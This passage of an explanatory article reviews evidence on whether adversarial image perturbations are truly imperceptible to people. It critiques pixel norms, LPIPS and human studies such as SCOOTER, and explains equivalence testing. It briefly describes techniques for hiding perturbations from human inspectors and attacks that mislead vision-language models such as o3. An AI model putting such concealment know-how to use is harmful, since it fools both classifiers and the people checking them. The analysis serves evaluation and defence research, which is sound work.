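The comparison also favours Deepception because it searches for the best positions in each picture, while the universal perturbation is the same for all of them. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouarti and Carmona cite 85% for the universal perturbation on the same network, from the work that introduced it. Deepception's lead over that figure would be only three points.

The evidence about human perception is much weaker. Ouarti and Carmona write that the faded patches are "not perceptible by humans" and that a patch at the chosen transparency is "unrecognizable to a human eye". These are different claims, because people may see an unrecognizable patch as a smudge without being able to tell that it shows part of a bicycle.

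Ouarti and Carmona report no test of either claim with human observers. They also give no pixel norm, so readers can't check whether the changes would fit within a usual limit. They support their statement that Deepception is less visible than the universal perturbation with a figure showing examples of both. In one caption, they say that the patches go where people can't perceive them, but the search rule uses only the network's scores. Their suggestion that a small patch could be harder to notice than noise across the whole picture may be true, but they didn't test it.

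If a viewer can make out a bicycle in the picture, the patch is less stealthy, and "mountain bike" is also a defensible answer, so the network has arguably not made a mistake. Two tasks would test separately whether people can detect a patch and whether they can recognise the object in it. In the first, people would see a picture with a patch and the same picture without it, and pick the one with the patch. In the second, they would see only the altered picture and choose the hidden object from a list of 20 categories. Someone could get nearly every answer right in the first task and still score 5% in the second, the score expected from guessing.

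### How other papers justified the claim

Calling a change imperceptible without testing people was common at the time. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured the size of a change with pixel norms. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, 50% used norms because earlier papers had, and 30% gave no justification. The paper describes the survey in only a few lines, so the exact shares are less important than the overall pattern.

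An earlier version of the paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), explains that researchers usually justify small changes by imagining an inspector who removes suspicious images before they reach the classifier. A norm measures the distance from the original image, but Sen and colleagues note that a real inspector may not have the original for comparison. They also found in an experiment that pixel norms poorly matched what people notice.

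Attacks that don't use a pixel budget have a similar problem. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on such attacks did not evaluate image quality, and that others relied on automated measures, which predict human perception poorly. Several used human judgments, but Fazlija and colleagues thought none measured imperceptibility adequately. Their definition compares people's ratings of altered and original images and allows a stated tolerance.

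Adversarial changes that are called imperceptible are sometimes visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that an attack leaves visible artefacts when it has to work reliably and efficiently against a robust network.

### An early test with people

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did test their attack on people. The attack alters 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits by setting a few pixels to full brightness. The algorithm picks pixels whose brightening raises the score of a chosen wrong digit and lowers the scores of the other digits. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

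The study had 349 online participants. They looked at original or altered images and answered two questions: is this a digit, and if so, which one? The main results were:

| Images | Called a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not stated | 71% |

Another experiment varied how much each pixel changed rather than how many pixels changed. People named about 90% of the digits correctly when pixels changed by the full range, and did about as well as on unaltered digits when pixels changed by at most 70% of that range.

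These results support the claim that people can still read most of the altered digits, although accuracy fell by about five percentage points even below the 14.29% level. They don't show that the changes were invisible, because participants never had to say whether an image looked altered. Papernot and colleagues infer that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation" from the fact that people still classified the digits correctly, but someone can read a 7 while noticing that it is covered in bright specks. A change to 14% of the pixels affects about 110 of them, and the paper itself describes the changes as speckles.

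The paper is also inconsistent about what the attack requires. In one place it says that changes must be indistinguishable to humans, but its experiment section requires only that people classify the altered image as the original digit. The weaker requirement may be enough for an attacker who wants a machine to misread a number that people read correctly.

Sen and colleagues criticise a later study by Sharif and others on similar grounds, because it asked people to categorise small thumbnails rather than say whether they noticed a change.

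### More recent tests

In some newer studies, participants judge the change directly. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with their originals. They correctly picked the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the paper's own patch attack and in 94.5% for an older one. The 94.5% shows that they were paying attention. But they could answer that both images looked clean, so someone who saw a slight difference and wasn't sure what it meant could avoid choosing. If they had been forced to choose, guessing alone would have given 50%.

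*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could spot altered images without seeing the originals. Half of the 50 images in its main test were altered. People labelled 42% of the altered images as perturbed at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, both far below the 80% for bird photographs at 8/255. The two studies used different attacks, pictures and instructions, and the budget alone doesn't determine what people notice. The paper concludes that 58% of the altered images pass a human check at 16/255, but the 42% is only a hit rate, which is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that people labelled as perturbed.

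A second test in the same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The instructions said that exactly half of the images were altered, but all 40 were. People selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two, including the paper's own. Because each person had to select half of the images, the four rates had to average 50%, and an attack could score 30% because the others looked worse. The test ranks the attacks by visibility, but it can't show that any of them is imperceptible.

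## How large must a change be before people notice it?

Most tests of adversarial images fix the size of a change and count how many people notice it. An experimenter can instead measure the just noticeable difference (JND) by strengthening a change step by step until people notice it. The JND varies when expressed in pixel values. In one experiment, people noticed an attack on a photograph of a panda when it moved the colour values by 4 levels out of 255, but they didn't notice a small altered rectangle on a photograph of a cat until the change reached 35 levels. Visibility depends on the pattern of the change and on the picture underneath it, neither of which pixel norms measure.

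### Ten ways to change a photograph

Sen and colleagues chose three photographs popular in adversarial research: a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each had 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. They altered each photograph in ten ways, which they call directions. Along each direction, the pattern of the change stays the same and only its strength grows.

Two directions came from standard attacks on Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. In the other eight directions, selected values moved towards the middle of the range, one level per step. These directions changed:

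- one red value, either at the centre of the picture or at a random place
- 288 values: scattered red values, red values around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, or all three colours of a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels
- 30,603 values, in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels
- all 268,203 values

Participants began with the original photograph. They pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change and the left arrow key to weaken it, and submitted the picture when it first looked different. For the eight designed directions, participants who saw no difference after 128 steps could give up.

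The experiment took place online with 68 people. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who submitted within two steps of that point in all four checks.

### The condition number

If a distance measure matched human perception, every just noticeable image would be equally far from the original, whatever the direction of the change. Sen and colleagues therefore calculate a condition number for each measure and photograph:

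κ = (largest distance to a just noticeable image) / (smallest distance to a just noticeable image)

The ideal value of κ is 1. Suppose people notice one kind of change at a distance of 10 and another at a distance of 2, so κ is 5. A budget of 2 keeps both kinds at or below the level at which people notice them, but it is only a fifth of that level for the first kind.

The true condition number could be higher than the measured one, because other directions might be more extreme than these ten. But random variation in people's answers would raise the measured value above 1 even for a perfect measure, so only values well above 1 are evidence of a mismatch.

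Besides pixel norms, Sen and colleagues tested three other kinds of measure. Earth mover's distance treats each image as a histogram of values and calculates the least movement needed to turn one histogram into the other. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows, and they subtract it from 1 to get a distance. The last measure is the distance between the images' features in Inception V3, meaning the 2,048 responses of its last hidden layer. The condition numbers were:

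| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 84,379 | 23,752 | 31,787 |
| 2-norm | 163 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| 3-norm | 20.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Infinity-norm | 17.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 79,777 | 23,300 | 30,031 |
| 1 − SSIM | 16,353 | 255,502 | 68,609 |
| Network features (2-norm) | 704 | 355 | 329 |

Even the best measure for each photograph has a condition number of 5.7, 7.6 or 17.1. These figures are based on the first quartile, the strength at which a quarter of the participants had noticed the change. In a second estimate, based on the medians of people who did not give up, the best values are between 11.2 and 14.

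The 1-norm does badly because it adds up all the changes. Moving every value by one level gives a 1-norm of 268,203, while moving a single value by 100 levels gives only 100. Earth mover's distance gives similar results because many slight shifts also add up to a large total. The 3-norm, the cube root of |δ₁|³ + |δ₂|³ + …, gives more weight to large individual changes. In the earlier version of the paper, Sen and colleagues also found that the 3-norm varied least across all the just noticeable images.

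The condition numbers are not fully comparable between measures. For small changes, 1 − SSIM grows with the square of the change, which roughly squares its condition numbers. The square root of 1 − SSIM would rank all images in the same order, but the panda's condition number would fall from 16,353 to about 128, below the 2-norm's 163.

For the macaw image, people noticed the PGD attack at a median 2-norm of 1,049, but they noticed a uniform change, which moves every value by the same amount, only at 4,402. Dividing each norm by about 518, the square root of the number of values in the image (268,203), gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average. It is about 2.0 levels out of 255 for PGD and 8.5 for the uniform change.

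Changing p would not make a pixel norm match what people notice, because every p-norm gives the same size to two changes that move the same number of values by the same amount. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, but at 62 levels when they were scattered. On the panda, they noticed changes to 288 values at 31 levels when these were all three colours of 96 pixels, but at 57.5 levels when they were scattered red values.

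People also noticed the large square on the panda at 6 levels, but they noticed the change to the whole picture only at 9.5 levels, even though it affects almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

### Two errors of a fixed budget

A budget of 8/255 is too small for the cat and too large for the panda. On the cat, people noticed the 8-by-12 rectangle at a median of 35 levels, but Inception V3 classified the animal as a lynx at 20. Between those strengths, the network misclassifies the image and the typical participant does not notice the change. A defender who prepares only for changes of up to 8 levels would miss such changes. Because 35 is a median, about half of the participants noticed the rectangle at that strength or earlier, so Sen and colleagues' claim that people cannot tell such images from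 the original is too strong.

People noticed the FGSM attack on the panda image at 4 levels, half the budget of 8. A defender who trains a network to resist attacks of up to 8 levels is partly preparing for attacks that a human inspector would catch.

Changing the budget can't correct both errors. A limit below 4 would exclude the visible attacks on the panda, but also more of the changes that people miss on the cat. A limit of 34 would include those changes but allow very obvious attacks on the panda.

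### How reliable are the thresholds?

The arrow keys may have made changes easier to see. Each press replaced one version of the picture with the next in the same place, so a change could appear as a flicker. Participants also knew that a change was coming and could go back to the original. An inspector who sees a single picture has none of these advantages, so a change would probably have to be larger for them to notice it.

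The experiment also doesn't separate sensitivity from bias, because participants decided for themselves how sure to be before submitting. They used their own screens at home, so screen size, brightness and viewing distance varied.

These problems matter more for the individual thresholds than for the condition numbers. The same people judged all ten directions on the same screens, so a habit of answering late would raise both the largest and the smallest distance. Flicker or screen size could still affect some patterns more than others, but the effects would have to differ by a large factor to explain the whole mismatch.

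A more serious problem is that people gave up in about half of the trials with a single changed red value, compared with 13.2% of all trials. Some of the remaining answers were probably guesses. The panda's median-based condition numbers imply that people who did not give up noticed a change to one red value at a median of about 35 levels, which is less than the 57.5 levels they needed for 288 scattered red values.

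The smallest 1-norm, 2-norm and 3-norm distances for the panda come from these doubtful answers. If we exclude them, the panda's published medians still give ratios of at least 9.4 for the 2-norm and 3.3 for the 3-norm, compared with 142.6 and 17.8 in the paper. The norms therefore still don't match perception, but the 3-norm may approximate it better than the paper's ratios would lead readers to think.

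The three photographs show that no tested measure works for every picture and every change, but they are too few to estimate how large the mismatch typically is.

### Small norms are neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether the difference between two images must have a small Lp-norm for them to look similar, and whether a small norm is enough.

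Two pictures can look much the same to people even when their pixel values differ greatly, as when one is a slightly turned or shifted copy of the other. In examples 32 pixels wide, such a movement changes at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values, and at least one value changes by 87% of the full range. People still see much the same picture, but a network classifies a picture of a horse as a truck.

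To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments with 399 people in total. Each person saw 25 small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures and another saw attacks meant to fool only a network. A third group saw changes of about the same size that were meant to fool people as well. The table shows how often people chose the right label:

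| Measure and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of a digit's pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6, photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity-norm of 0.1, photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the third group's digits by hand in a photo editor, for example by turning one digit into another with a few strokes. For the photographs, an algorithm started from a picture at the same pixel distance from the original and with low structural similarity to it.

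The 3% is evidence against norms, because people who read a different digit must be seeing a different picture. As with Papernot and colleagues' digits, the 97% doesn't show that the changes were invisible.

The size of the changes is a bigger limitation. An infinity-norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the common budget of 8/255, and a 2-norm of 6 on these small pictures is a root-mean-square change of about 28/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, though such limits might also rule out many successful attacks on networks.

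They also found counterexamples for SSIM. Replacing one actor's face with another's left the SSIM at 0.95 out of 1, while adding noise to the original picture lowered it to 0.87. Slightly turning and shifting the horse lowered its SSIM to 0.36.

### Contrast sensitivity and masking

Equal pixel changes are not equally visible, in part because people are more sensitive to some scales of detail than to others. A busy background can also hide a pattern that would be visible on a plain one.

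Vision scientists measure a pattern's scale in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark alternations within one degree of the visual field (roughly the width of a fingernail at arm's length). Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast a person can detect. It peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree and declines for coarser and finer patterns, according to *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

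Visibility depends on the viewing distance. Suppose a screen shows 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, which is typical of a modern monitor. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has 30 cycles per degree, far above the frequency at which people are most sensitive to contrast. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels has 3 cycles per degree and is much easier to see at the same contrast. If the viewer moves to half the distance, the fine pattern has 15 cycles per degree and becomes easier to see, although its pixel norm hasn't changed.

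Reduced sensitivity to broad patterns may also partly explain why people needed 8.5 levels to notice the uniform change to the macaw. That change had no boundary and shifted large areas of the image together, whereas PGD adds a finer pattern.

The second property is masking. The more contrast a visible background pattern has, the more contrast an added pattern must have for people to detect it. A faint grain that stands out against a clear sky may disappear in fur or leaves. But a very faint background pattern can make an added pattern easier to detect if the two line up.

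These effects apply near the threshold. Well above it, patterns of the same contrast look about equally strong whether they are coarse or fine, so people's thresholds don't predict how bad an obvious change will look.

### Hiding changes in busy regions

An attacker can use masking by changing only the busy parts of a photograph. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, by Göpfert and colleagues, does this by calculating the local entropy around each pixel:

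S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each grey level in the pixel's neighbourhood. S is 0 if the neighbourhood has only one grey level, and rises as the levels become more numerous and more evenly spread. The attack leaves pixels with low entropy unchanged and repeatedly makes small changes to the others until the network gives the chosen wrong answer. Because fewer pixels change, each may have to change more.

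Göpfert and colleagues tested the idea with 35 people and 80 ImageNet photographs. They attacked each photograph once with an ordinary attack on the whole picture and once with the entropy-based version, until Inception V3 was at least 99% confident in the wrong category. People saw 240 pairs side by side for five seconds each and said whether the two pictures were identical. A third of the pairs were.

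People called more than half of the entropy-based attacks identical to the original, but fewer than half of the ordinary ones. The average difference in how often they answered "identical" was about 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

Göpfert and colleagues also conclude that people do not perceive the entropy-based images as different from the originals, but their data contradict this. People called these pairs identical significantly less often than they did truly identical pairs, so they noticed at least some of the changes. In the appendix, Göpfert and colleagues mention faint marks around strong edges. Entropy can be high beside an edge even where the surface is smooth and there is little to hide a change.

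### LPIPS and other learned measures

A distance measure can take account of patterns and backgrounds by comparing how a trained network responds to two images. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network, such as AlexNet, and record the responses in several layers. At each position, a layer gives a list of numbers, one per filter.
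2. Scale every list to a length of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the balance between filters counts.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(width × height) so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the numbers for each image into one long list, and take the 2-norm of the difference between the two lists.

The original LPIPS also weights the filters to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. They call any distance of this kind a neural perceptual distance, and use it instead of a pixel norm to limit how much an attack can change an image.

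LPIPS includes early network layers, which retain the details of the picture. Sen and colleagues tested features from only the last hidden layer, where a successful attack has a large effect by design. For the macaw, the just noticeable image had a median feature distance of 13.6 for PGD but 1.8 for changes to 288 scattered red values.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Online participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers. When the two images were identical, participants said "different" only 4.1% of the time.

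The average LPIPS distance of an attack, calculated with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of its images that people called different. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than the 2-norm. But the 0.94 correlation compares averages for whole attacks, and some of it arises because each attack is easier to see at higher strengths. It doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

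LPIPS is still useful for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on attacks within an LPIPS limit and then tested it on five other kinds of attack. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for the better of two networks trained with pixel norms.

### Testing the measures on human thresholds

Hammou and colleagues ran standard psychophysical tests with 34 distance and quality measures in the role of the observer. They gave each measure pairs of images with and without a faint striped patch, on a plain, striped or noisy background, and compared its output with human thresholds. An alignment score near 1 means that the output rises with the patch's contrast relative to the human threshold, and is similar for different patterns at the same multiple of it. This is close to the logic of the condition number. Some of the scores were:

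| Measure | Plain background | Striped background | Noisy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (from squared pixel error) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

LPIPS reproduces masking well, although nobody trained it to do so. It is much worse on plain backgrounds, where nothing hides a faint change, so an attacker who relied on it could misjudge how visible a change to a clear sky would be. SSIM puts too much weight on fine detail, and PSNR responds equally to changes at all scales.

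HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP contain explicit models of human vision. ColorVideoVDP's score of 0.89 on plain backgrounds is partly circular, because ColorVideoVDP uses the same contrast sensitivity model that Hammou and colleagues used to predict the human thresholds. HDR-VDP-3 has the highest average score of the six, but the tests used simple patterns, not adversarial changes to photographs.

Newer networks have a similar weakness. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested the image encoders of 45 large models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. The models matched people most closely on masking, but none of those examined in detail followed the human contrast sensitivity curve. DINOv2 came closest to human vision overall.

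LPIPS also seems to fail a test like Sen and colleagues' on altered pictures. *MAME* (2025) measured people's thresholds for changes along directions taken from different layers of a network. People were less sensitive to changes based on low-level features, such as those in the first layer. At the threshold, images with these changes were further from the originals in both LPIPS and contrast than images with other changes. A measure that matched perception would have given the same distance for every layer.

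## How can a study show that people cannot tell altered images from originals?

No distance measure reliably predicts what people notice, so authors who call a change imperceptible have to test it on people. Showing that people see no difference is harder than showing that they see one, because a small or careless study will often miss a difference that people can see. Fazlija and colleagues built the SCOOTER framework for this purpose and found that people noticed all six attacks they tested. Two recent attack papers report much lower detection rates from their own user studies. In one of them, however, the rate at which people wrongly flagged clean images shows that they could see the changes fairly well.

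### Why a non-significant difference proves little

Most experiments start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that two conditions do not differ. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference. A higher value means only that the experiment failed to rule out equality, and it may not have ruled out a large difference either.

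Suppose people rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). For each person, the researcher subtracts the average rating of the altered pictures from that of the originals. Suppose the average gap is 0.30, and the gaps vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average gap, is 0.8/√n for n people. With 16 people it is 0.20, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and p is 0.13. With 400 people it is 0.04, and p is far below 0.001. The pictures and the average gap are the same in both studies, but an author who treats a high p-value as proof of invisibility would call the change imperceptible in the smaller one.

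Under that rule, a study is more likely to succeed if it is small or if its participants are inattentive. Someone who clicks at random gives altered and original pictures the same rating on average. In an ordinary experiment, such people obscure the effect that the researchers hope to find, but here they help produce the result the researchers want.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, for example, concludes that its attack, M-Attack-V2, is no more noticeable to people than its predecessor, despite making slightly larger pixel changes. In its second user study, ten people picked out 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of the predecessor's. But the selection rates have a spread of 8 to 10 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation between participants, the results are also compatible with a difference of about 9 points.

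### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap she would consider negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true gap lies outside this margin, and she has to find evidence against it.

The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With a margin of 0.2, the lower test tries to rule out that people rate altered pictures as more real than originals by more than 0.2. The upper test tries to rule out that they rate originals as more real by more than 0.2. Each test measures how far the observed gap is from one edge of the margin, in standard errors:

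lower test: (gap + 0.2) / standard error

upper test: (0.2 − gap) / standard error

A large positive result gives a small p-value. Both p-values must be below 0.05 before the researcher can call the two sets of pictures equivalent. The table applies the tests to four invented studies, using the bell curve to calculate p and the same standard deviation of 0.8 between people:

| People | Gap | Standard error | p for any difference | p, lower test | p, upper test |
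|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The 16-person study is inconclusive because it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. It could not have shown equivalence even if the observed gap had been exactly zero, because the edge of the margin would still have been only one standard error away. The studies with 256 and 1,600 people both show equivalence. The 1,600-person study also shows a statistically significant difference, which means that people rate the two sets differently, but by less than the researcher cares about.

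### How SCOOTER chooses and questions people

In a SCOOTER test, the margin is the largest gap allowed between the average ratings of altered and original images. It is the tolerance in Fazlija and colleagues' definition of imperceptibility. The test compares altered images with the set of pictures the originals came from, rather than with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small or badly lit, and people find some of them suspicious. Altered pictures can therefore look slightly odd and still pass if the originals look equally odd.

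Random answers make a finding of equivalence more likely, so SCOOTER screens its participants heavily. They work on a laptop or desktop computer and must first read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake, since many of these attacks change colours. They then read an explanation of common edits and must pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 11% of the time. These test edits were made by hand to avoid training people on any particular attack.

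The main task includes six attention checks, three using badly damaged pictures and three using pictures with written instructions. Anyone who fails two is excluded. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained at the end. Seventeen had failed the colour test, although everyone had declared normal colour vision. Some of them had apparently overlooked the option for plates without a digit.

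Each participant rates 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order. The software draws the two groups independently, so people rarely see both versions of a picture. There is no time limit, and the median time per picture was between 5 and 8 seconds in every experiment. The five-point scale also records how sure people are, which a yes/no answer would not.

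This procedure favours detection because the participants have shown that they can spot edits, they know that some pictures are edited, and a leaderboard rewards correct ratings. It is therefore a demanding test, and an attack that fails it might still go unnoticed by someone who has no reason to look for it.

### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

The conclusion of an equivalence test depends on its margin, and Fazlija and colleagues based theirs on their first three experiments. For each experiment, they simulated 50 million smaller studies by repeatedly drawing 50 of its participants at random. In the first experiment, the average rating of unaltered photographs was 0.92, but it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 across the simulated studies. The choice of participants alone could move the average by almost 0.2, and the researchers used that as the margin.

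This margin has the advantage of coming from data, but it measures sampling variation, not how large a gap matters. It also depends on how many people the researchers recruited. The other two experiments had 61 participants each, so random groups of 50 overlapped more and their averages varied less. Data from either experiment would have given a margin of about 0.15 by the same method.

A gap of 0.2 can also matter for some purposes. If 95% of altered images got the same ratings as the originals and the other 5% dropped from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", the average would fall by exactly 0.2. An attack could therefore come close to passing even if one altered image in twenty was an obvious fake. A 5% chance of catching each fake might be enough for a guard who checks thousands of pictures, and it would be too high for an attacker who needs every image to pass.

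### Six attacks that people noticed

SCOOTER's experiments covered three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Each attack had its own participants, 346 in total, who gave 17,300 ratings of unaltered photographs and 17,300 of altered ones. The last column gives the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the network:

| Attack | People | Unaltered | Altered | Gap | Fooled the network |
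|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv (colour) | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin of 0.2, so the doubts about that margin do not affect the conclusion. Over all six experiments, the average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures differed by about 1.7 standard deviations.

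For every attack, the lower test gave p < 10⁻²² and the upper test gave p = 1.000. The lower test only rules out that the altered images looked clearly more real than the originals, which nobody would have expected. The upper test's p-value means that if the true gap were exactly 0.2, a study would almost certainly have found a smaller gap than the one observed, so the results offer no support for equivalence.

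Fazlija and colleagues conclude from the nonsignificant upper tests that people rated the originals as more real. This inference repeats the mistake they warn against, because an equivalence test can also fail when the study is too small, as in the 16-person example. Their conclusion is still right, because the p-values are so close to 1. The p-value for the opposite claim, that the gap is larger than 0.2, is 1 minus the p-value of the upper test. If the upper test's p-value rounds to 1.000, the p-value for the opposite claim is at most 0.0005, which is strong evidence that people saw a difference.

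AdvPP, which sharpens edges slightly and distorts parts of the background, came closest to passing. Its altered images averaged −0.52, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". It also made people doubt the unaltered photographs, which averaged 0.59 in that experiment and 0.92 to 1.03 in four of the others. Participants took about 23 minutes on average for AdvPP and ACA, compared with 18 or 19 for the rest. People rate images relative to the others they see in the session, so the gap between the ratings of originals and altered images is a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the altered images alone. ACA has a smaller gap than SemanticAdv, even though people rated its altered images lower.

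The ranking is still approximate, because people rated only images that had fooled the network. AdvPP succeeded on about 240 of 2,966 photographs and Natural Color Fool on more than 2,700. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs that needed only small changes.

The experiments tested only attacks without a pixel-norm limit, so they provide no direct evidence about changes within a budget such as 8/255. All the attacks targeted the same network, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, and Fazlija and colleagues used photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. This may partly explain why the results differ from those in the paper that introduced cAdv, in which people preferred recoloured images to originals 43.7% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the sample images in the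 original papers had similar but weaker distortions.

To check whether the choice of network mattered, they tested the altered images on four ordinary networks. An attack's visibility had almost no relation to how many of these networks it fooled. But the images had all been made to fool the robust network, so a better check would run each attack against an ordinary network and have people rate the resulting images.

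### Can a model or a quality metric replace the participants?

Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a full SCOOTER study at about £215. For less than $5, they could have GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rate every image on the same scale. They gave it one image at a time and instructions based on those for people. The table also shows an overall score from eight automatic quality metrics, where a higher score should mean more convincing images:

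| Attack | Gap for people | GPT-4o's average rating | Altered images GPT-4o rated below 0 | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 0.50 | 29% | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | −0.63 | 61% | 11 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | −0.91 | 89% | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | −1.51 | 89% | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | −1.41 | 90% | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | −1.50 | 95% | 31 |

GPT-4o and people ranked the same three attacks first, in the same order. But GPT-4o seems to miss most of AdvPP's images, which are where a substitute for human judges would be most useful.

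GPT-4o missed many of AdvPP's altered images partly because it was biased toward calling images unmodified. It gave a positive rating to 95.8% of unaltered photographs, so its false-alarm rate was at most 4.2%. With a hit rate of 29%, that gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.2, which means GPT-4o could separate AdvPP's images from originals to some extent. A researcher who wants a cheap first check should therefore compare the model's ratings of altered and unaltered images, as SCOOTER does for people, instead of counting how many altered images the model flags.

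GPT-4o's results are weak evidence of how current models would do at this task. The M-Attack-V2 paper gives some examples from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In some of them, o3 detected suspicious marks but its final answer still described what the attacker intended. A model can apparently detect an alteration and still be misled by it, so its final answer alone does not show whether it detected one.

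The automatic metrics did worse: their overall score ranks Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the easiest to detect. One metric, the Fréchet distance, compares the features of all the altered images with those of all the originals, and a lower distance should be better. It was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. The number of images may explain much of this difference, since estimates of the distance tend to be too high for small sets and AdvPP had less than a tenth as many images. The comparison therefore shows that the metric is unsuitable here, but not necessarily that unrealistic colours improve its score.

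Metrics that compare each altered image with its own original avoid that problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15, and TOPIQ, the best overall, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings. For cAdv, AdvPP and ACA, its correlation was close to zero. One reason may be that these metrics measure the difference from the original, which SCOOTER's participants rarely saw.

### What a flagging rate leaves out

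In the first user study of M-Attack-V2, people flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The same 42% can come from observers with very different abilities:

| Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 42% | 10% | 1.08 |
| 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

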